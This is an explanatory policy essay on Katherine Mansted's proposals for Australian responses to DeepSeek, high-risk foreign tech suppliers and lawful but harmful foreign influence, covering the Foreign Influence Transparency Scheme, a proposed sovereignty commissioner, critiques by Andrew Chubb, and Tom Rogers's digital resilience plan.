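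Wanning Sun and Marina Zhang, writing for the University of Technology Sydney (2025), described DeepSeek as part of a new generation of Chinese companies that put foundational research before quick profits, which is nearly the opposite of what Mansted expected. But one company isn't enough to judge a whole country by. DeepSeek also began with money from a hedge fund, outside the state programmes she was criticising, so her doubts about state direction may be sounder than her doubts about Chinese research.

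In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. Limited access to chips seems to explain much of this gap. DeepSeek got unusually good results from the chips it had, which would be surprising if Chinese firms mainly lacked ideas. According to The Strategist's *DeepSeek's disruption* (2025), DeepSeek's chief executive denied getting round the export controls and said they had spurred the company to reduce China's reliance on American technology.

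Putting a percentage on this would be a mistake. Researchers need chips to try out new ideas as well as to train finished models, so a chip shortage also weakens basic research. DeepSeek's low costs are a poor guide too, because the widely quoted figure of about $5.6 million covered only the final training of the model underlying R1, not earlier experiments.

### What Mansted wanted Australia to do about DeepSeek

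Mansted and Alastair MacGibbon called for public rules on high-risk foreign suppliers on 29 January 2025, within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1. In Cyber Daily's *CyberCX recommends DeepSeek's use be restricted for government, critical infrastructure* (2025), Mansted said such rules would spare the country from "playing catch-up every time there is a new breakthrough".

Her company, CyberCX, judged it "almost certain" that the Chinese government could direct and control DeepSeek, its models and its users' data. It also warned that the app gave answers biased towards the Communist Party's aims and stored personal information in China. It recommended that government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and holders of sensitive data consider restricting access. According to The Guardian, Mansted said customers had already asked CyberCX for advice.

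The government did complete a framework for judging suppliers in December 2024. But Tony Burke, the Home Affairs minister, refused to publish it, saying that secrecy protected the process and national security information, according to iTnews' *Gov says tech vendor review framework now finalised*. The Department of Home Affairs' *Technology Vendor Review Framework* page says the aim was not to ban suppliers or single out particular countries. For private companies, Mansted's case for publication is stronger, because they can't plan around criteria they haven't seen. The government could publish the criteria while keeping its intelligence on individual suppliers secret.

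In early February the head of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to keep DeepSeek's products off their systems, as the department's *PSPF Direction Update* (2025) records. MacGibbon wanted the government to extend the ban to critical infrastructure and the wider business community, according to a news report reposted by Senator Paterson.

Emilie Dye disagreed in the Centre for Independent Studies' *Authoritarian bans on AI won't work*. She thought a malicious user could do as much harm with ChatGPT or Claude, that every algorithm had some bias, and that broad restrictions would set a precedent for government control of technology. Her first point is fair, but it doesn't answer the concern about data, because Chinese law can compel a company to hand information to the state, whatever its users intend.

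That concern is strongest for DeepSeek's own app, which sends what people type to China. DeepSeek also lets anyone download its models, and an Australian company can run one on its own computers without sending data abroad. Any political bias from training would remain. Information Age's *'Sovereign' Australian AI uses part of China's DeepSeek model* (2026) reported that Agentaus 1, from the Australian company Trellis Data, was built partly on a DeepSeek model. A rule based only on the supplier's nationality would miss a product like this, so public rules of the kind Mansted wanted would also have to cover where a supplier's models come from.

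## How did Mansted think a democracy should answer foreign influence that is lawful but harmful?

Mansted wanted Australia to judge foreign influence by the risk it posed and to help citizens, companies and universities deal with most of it themselves. Police and security agencies would focus on the worst cases.

Australia made foreign interference a crime in 2018. The offences cover covert, deceptive or coercive conduct carried out on behalf of a foreign power with the aim of influencing Australian politics or harming national security. Foreign influence is a much broader term, covering any attempt by a foreign state or its agents to shape another country's politics, economy or society, and most of it is lawful. The head of ASIO, Australia's domestic security agency, gave an example of the difference in 2022, in remarks reproduced in the Parliament of Australia's *Scheme establishment and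 operation*. He said that publicly praising an odious foreign regime isn't interference, but that it could be if the speaker is following the regime's secret instructions and the aim is to affect Australian politics.

That year Parliament also created the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme (FITS), a public register for people who lobby politicians, try to sway political debate or hand out money for political ends on behalf of a foreign government, a foreign political organisation or someone closely tied to either. Deliberately failing to register can bring up to five years in prison. Foreign governments are free to promote their interests in Australia as long as they do so openly. Mansted asked what Australia should do when influence is lawful but still harms the country.

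### Why she wanted citizens involved

In *The Public Square in the Digital Age*, a 2018 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Mansted studied secret or deceptive operations that use digital technology to undermine democratic institutions. She thought Australia was leaving these to counter-espionage and computer specialists, even though the operations threatened individual rights as much as national security. She called for a "whole-of-society" response and made 15 recommendations. Some were for the government, such as disrupting attackers with cyber operations and regulating social media companies. Others would make the public harder to fool, such as well-funded independent media and standards for certifying that recordings are genuine. She also advised leaders to talk about Australia's vulnerabilities rather than particular adversaries.

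A year later, Mansted made public involvement her main theme in *Activating People Power to Counter Foreign Interference and Coercion*. *Engaging the public to counter foreign interference*, published in The Strategist, gives the reasoning. People reading a false rumour, unlike people under siege, may not know that someone is attacking them. If the government wants the public to believe it when it blames a foreign state, it has to earn their trust beforehand, for example by regularly explaining who was behind cyberattacks and how it knows. The article also criticised security experts for staying aloof while officials in economic and social policy went on listening tours.

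### The domestic grey zone

Military planners use "grey zone" for hostile acts that stop short of war, such as China's use of fishing boats as a militia in the South China Sea. Mansted (2021) applied the term to domestic politics in *The Domestic Security Grey Zone*, where it means foreign influence that is lawful but conflicts with a democracy's interests, values or sovereignty.

Mansted wanted people to place foreign activities on a line from low risk to high, with unlawful interference at the far end, rather than sort each one into "influence" or "interference". An embassy's film festival would be near the low end. A foreign government that funds university research in return for a say over the curriculum would be further along, and one that bribes a politician would be at the far end. An activity can move along the line as circumstances change.

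Mansted used four features of military grey-zone conflict to describe foreign influence that is lawful but harmful. Such activity stays below the threshold for a legal response, so officials are left to choose between measures that are too weak or too extreme, and they may end up doing nothing.

Foreign influence is also deniable, because governments can work through online trolls or friendly private groups. Intelligence agencies may know who is responsible but be unable to prove it without exposing their sources, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

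In a grey-zone campaign, a state uses trade, media and personal contacts together. Authoritarian governments find this easier because they control more of their own society. Australia split its defences among agencies, with the foreign affairs department dealing with foreign disinformation, Home Affairs and Defence with cyber interference, and ASIO with human agents.

Finally, they are incremental. A state broadcaster can spend years building a foreign audience with harmless programmes, then use it in a crisis. In 2019 the English-language page of China's CGTN reported that protesters in Hong Kong had an American-made grenade launcher, but the weapons were toys. By the time a democracy notices the harm, it is too late to deter the other government. It has to make that government stop, which is harder because the government would be embarrassed to back down.

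These features make some influence hard to resist, but they don't distinguish harmful influence from harmless influence. All lawful conduct is below the legal threshold. A friendly government seeking a trade deal may also work slowly, through several channels and with the help of business groups. Whether its campaign belongs in the grey zone therefore depends on Australia's interests and values, which Australians disagree about.

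### What is different at home

Mansted knew that the military comparison had limits. Many of the people involved in domestic influence have political rights. An Australian who repeats Beijing's view of Taiwan may simply believe it. Others may be afraid to speak. Mansted cited a 2018 study that found almost no political coverage of China on the WeChat channels of Chinese-language news providers. She accepted that this might reflect a lack of interest but also suspected self-censorship, because there was evidence that WeChat monitored conversations outside China.

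She also thought each country would need its own response. International rules govern military conduct, but societies differ about how much foreign influence they will accept.

Her last difference was reciprocity, the idea that influence should be able to flow both ways. After an American basketball executive tweeted support for the Hong Kong protesters in 2019, the Chinese company Tencent cancelled streaming of some games, and the league apologised. Chinese pressure had limited what an American could say about China, while Americans had no comparable power over political speech there. Reciprocity is easier to check than intent, but almost any deal with a closed country would fail the test, including deals that hurt nobody.

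### What she proposed

Mansted thought a democracy should explain foreign influence to the public, because publishing the facts alone achieved little. One sponsored trip may look harmless until people learn that the same foreign agency has sponsored dozens. She called for "active transparency", which an Australian Sovereignty Commissioner would provide. The commissioner would report each year on foreign influence by country and sector, run the Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme (FITS), manage a website for advice and complaints, and visit the communities most at risk. Mansted wanted the commissioner to be independent of the security agencies because she thought that how much influence to accept was a political question, which the public should debate openly.

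She also wanted to fix FITS, which relied on people to register themselves. If they didn't, officials could send a non-binding notice or seek a criminal prosecution, with little in between. No sensible prosecutor would take someone to court over an out-of-date entry. Civil penalties, which are fines that require less proof than a criminal conviction, would make small breaches worth pursuing. Mansted also suggested lower registration thresholds for the media and universities, where an activity can have influence even if nobody intends it.

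Other proposals would apply whether or not a foreign state was involved. Mansted wanted stronger laws on privacy and social media disinformation, more support for foreign-language and regional journalism, and clearer secrecy laws so that reporters would be less afraid to cover national security. This is probably the most practical part of her plan. A good privacy law, for example, protects people from spies, stalkers and fraudsters who would misuse their location data, without anyone having to tell them apart.

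### Five questions for a dating app

Mansted wrote five questions for organisations considering a foreign partner. One of her examples of a sensitive business is the maker of a dating app that uses machine learning. Suppose a foreign fund offers such a company $5 million for a fifth of its shares, a seat on the board and a copy of its user data.

| Mansted's question | What the founders find |
|---|---|
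| Is the sector sensitive? | Yes. The app holds private messages, locations and sexual preferences, which a spy could use for blackmail. |
| Is the relationship reciprocal and fair? | No. The fund's home country bars foreigners from owning similar apps, and the fund wants the company to delete profiles that mention a protest movement. |
| Do you know who you're dealing with? | Not yet. A holding company owns the fund and won't name its shareholders. |
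| Do you know the foreign government's system and priorities? | Yes. It has made AI a national priority and can order companies to hand over data. |
| Are you upholding your own values? | Not if they accept. They promised users that they would never share private messages. |

The founders could refuse to share data or delete profiles, and insist on knowing who owns the fund. Even if the fund agreed, its board member might ask for the data again a year later. Mansted's questions don't produce a score, so the founders must decide for themselves when to walk away. They can't force the fund to tell the truth, and if the company is running out of money, they have a strong reason to be optimistic. FITS wouldn't help either, because buying shares in a dating app isn't an attempt to influence politics.

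A government has more power. American officials forced the Chinese company Kunlun to sell the dating app Grindr, reportedly because they feared what could happen to users' data. The founders in the example would need a regulator that could force a sale, or at least make the fund name its owners.

If the fund came from New Zealand, the second and fourth answers would be more reassuring. But the app would still hold the same data, and careless security could still expose it.

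### Is "Chinese influence" one problem?

Andrew Chubb, who studies Chinese politics at Lancaster University, argued in 2021 that Australia had mistakenly treated many different problems as a single threat called "Chinese influence". He agreed that many of the concerns were well founded, but he distinguished threats to national security from threats to individual rights and to academic freedom. He also considered many pro-Beijing activities a normal use of democratic rights.

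Chubb thought combining these problems led people to misdiagnose them. If a foreign donor can buy access to politicians, part of the problem is that access is for sale. Exaggerating the Chinese Communist Party's power may also help the party intimidate emigrants. Problems treated as national security matters tend to go to agencies that work with less public scrutiny and are poorly suited to protecting migrants' rights. Suspicion of a whole community also damages the trust those agencies depend on.

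Chubb's main example is a 2017 by-election in Bennelong, a Sydney electorate where more than a fifth of voters were of Chinese origin. Media reports suggested that Beijing was trying to influence the result. Chubb found the evidence weak. The main item was an anonymous letter on WeChat, which doesn't seem to have circulated widely. The government kept the seat, but six months later it cited interference in the by-election when it pushed its new security laws through Parliament.

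Chubb was criticising the wider debate, and Mansted's plan avoids several of the mistakes he described. She wanted a narrow criminal law that applied equally to every country, a commissioner outside the security agencies, and general protections such as privacy law. She also warned that more talk about foreign influence could encourage xenophobia and lead people to overestimate the threat.

Her continuum is harder to defend against him because it puts a frightened student, a bad research contract and a bribed politician on one scale of risk to the nation. The student may need protection from threats, the university may need better rules on academic freedom, and the politician may need to go to prison. People can't choose among these responses just by knowing which case is riskier.

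The commissioner's proposed reports could also cause harm. Mansted wanted the commissioner to map organisations commonly involved in influence and to publish figures for each country. A lawful Chinese-Australian club could appear on such a map because of who its president had met. Organising the reports by type of harm and giving people a chance to reply before publication would each reduce this danger.

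### What Australia has done since

The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security (PJCIS) reviewed FITS in March 2024 and concluded, in the Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 4*, that the scheme had failed. The register had only 127 entries by February 2024, and prosecutors had brought no cases under the FITS law. Officials had concentrated almost entirely on China, with little success. They issued a provisional notice that the University of Sydney's Confucius Institute was related to a foreign government, but withdrew it a month later after the institute changed its governance. An earlier review had found that journalists and parliamentary inquiries revealed more foreign influence than FITS did, which supports Mansted's view of the media.

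The committee agreed with Mansted that officials needed options short of prosecution, but it didn't recommend civil penalties. It wanted the head of the Attorney-General's Department to be able to register people against their will and publicly name those who should have registered. Mansted had worried that people already saw FITS as a blacklist, and naming people this way would make that description more accurate.

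The committee also wanted FITS to keep the same rules for every country. Britain's newer scheme allows ministers to set tougher rules for states they consider especially risky. The committee feared that a short list of such states would encourage governments that weren't on it.

It saw no need for an independent sovereignty commissioner "at this juncture". But in June 2024, Canada's Parliament passed a law to create an independent commissioner and a public register. Richard Fadden, a former head of Canada's intelligence service, told MPs that the commissioner would need less proof to fine someone than a criminal court needs to convict, according to openparliament.ca. This is close to the combination that Mansted had recommended.

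The Australian government accepted that FITS had failed. It promised an overhaul and set aside $2.1 million for it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Government response to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security report*. But an article on the website of opposition senator Paterson (2025) reported the following January that the reform still hadn't happened. It is unclear whether a bill has followed.

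The government made more progress on the Foreign Arrangements Scheme, a separate system for agreements that state and local governments and public universities make with foreign bodies. It accepted all 23 recommendations of an independent review, according to the Minister for Foreign Affairs' *Response to the independent review of the Foreign Arrangements Scheme* (2025). In July 2026 the PJCIS began examining a bill to make the changes (PJCIS, 2026).

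Criminal prosecutions have been rare. In December 2023 a jury convicted Di Sanh Duong, a Melbourne community leader, of preparing for foreign interference. He had arranged a donation to a hospital and involved a federal minister in it. The donation was lawful, but prosecutors said Duong hoped to cultivate the minister for the Chinese Communist Party's benefit. Mansted had cited a former British diplomat who wanted Australian law to cover the potential for interference. Duong's conviction shows that it already did to some extent, if prosecutors could prove intent. In August 2025 police charged a Chinese national with secretly collecting information about a Buddhist group in Canberra.

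The Department of Home Affairs has taken on some of the work that Mansted wanted a commissioner to do. In 2021 she thought the national coordinator lacked the public profile for this work, but on the department's *Countering foreign interference* page the coordinator now addresses the public directly and refers people to advice in 23 languages. The coordinator still works inside a security department, however, and still contrasts legitimate influence with interference without describing anything in between.

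Her proposals for general laws have had mixed results. A 2024 bill would have given the communications regulator more power over how online platforms handled misinformation and disinformation. Critics feared censorship, and the government dropped the bill that November because it didn't have the votes in the Senate. Parliament did strengthen privacy law that year, in part by letting people sue over serious invasions of privacy. In August 2026 it also passed a bill connected with a proposed payment scheme for news businesses, according to OPAX's *News Journalism Payments (Consequential Amendments) Bill 2026* (2026). The scheme could help with the shortage of local news, depending on who gets the money.

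### Rogers's smaller plan

Tom Rogers was Australia's Electoral Commissioner from 2014 to 2024. In his College paper *AI, digital literacy and the future of democracy*, Rogers (2025) shared Mansted's view that informed citizens were a better defence than heavy regulation, but he wanted to ban less. The bans would cover deception about the voting process, such as false polling dates, people posing as election officials, and AI-generated calls telling people not to vote. They wouldn't cover false political opinions. This would avoid much of the argument that sank the 2024 bill, but it would leave most foreign disinformation lawful.

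Rogers doubted that labels on false posts would help much, because people may assume that anything without a label is true. A better option was to attach a tamper-proof record to a photo or video showing where it came from. Mansted had recommended something similar in 2018.

Rogers proposed a National Digital Resilience Council in place of a powerful commissioner. The council could begin as a small, temporary forum of agencies using their existing staff, with academics and civil society groups also taking part. A government could set it up quickly but could also close it quickly, and officials on the council would find it harder to criticise their own departments than an independent commissioner would.

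### Would citizens do the work?

Mansted thought Australians were "arguably" ready to take on more of the burden. She cited a 2020 Lowy Institute poll in which most people wanted Australia to follow its democratic values abroad even at an economic cost. But supporting a principle in a poll is easier than turning down $5 million, as the founders of the dating app would have to do.

The College's own consultation of more than 20,000 Australians is somewhat better evidence. It was the kind of listening tour that security experts had neglected in 2019, and it suggests that many people will discuss national security if asked. It doesn't show that they will investigate a business partner, report a threat or give up a profitable contract.

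The record of FITS is less encouraging. The law requires people to register their political work for foreign governments, but officials mostly rely on them to come forward, at some risk to their reputations, and few have. The people with the most to disclose also had the strongest reasons not to register, so this isn't a fair test of the whole public. Still, it suggests that Mansted's plan would work better where helping is easy, such as learning to recognise a false story, than where people would lose money or friends by helping.

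Even the cheap tasks need better evidence. Rogers recommended "prebunking", which teaches people about common tricks before they meet them, and called its benefits modest but durable. In the YouTube trial Rogers cited, viewers were slightly better at recognising manipulation when tested within about a day of watching a short video. To find out whether the lesson lasts, researchers would have to test people again months later, preferably during an election campaign, and check what they share as well as what they recognise.
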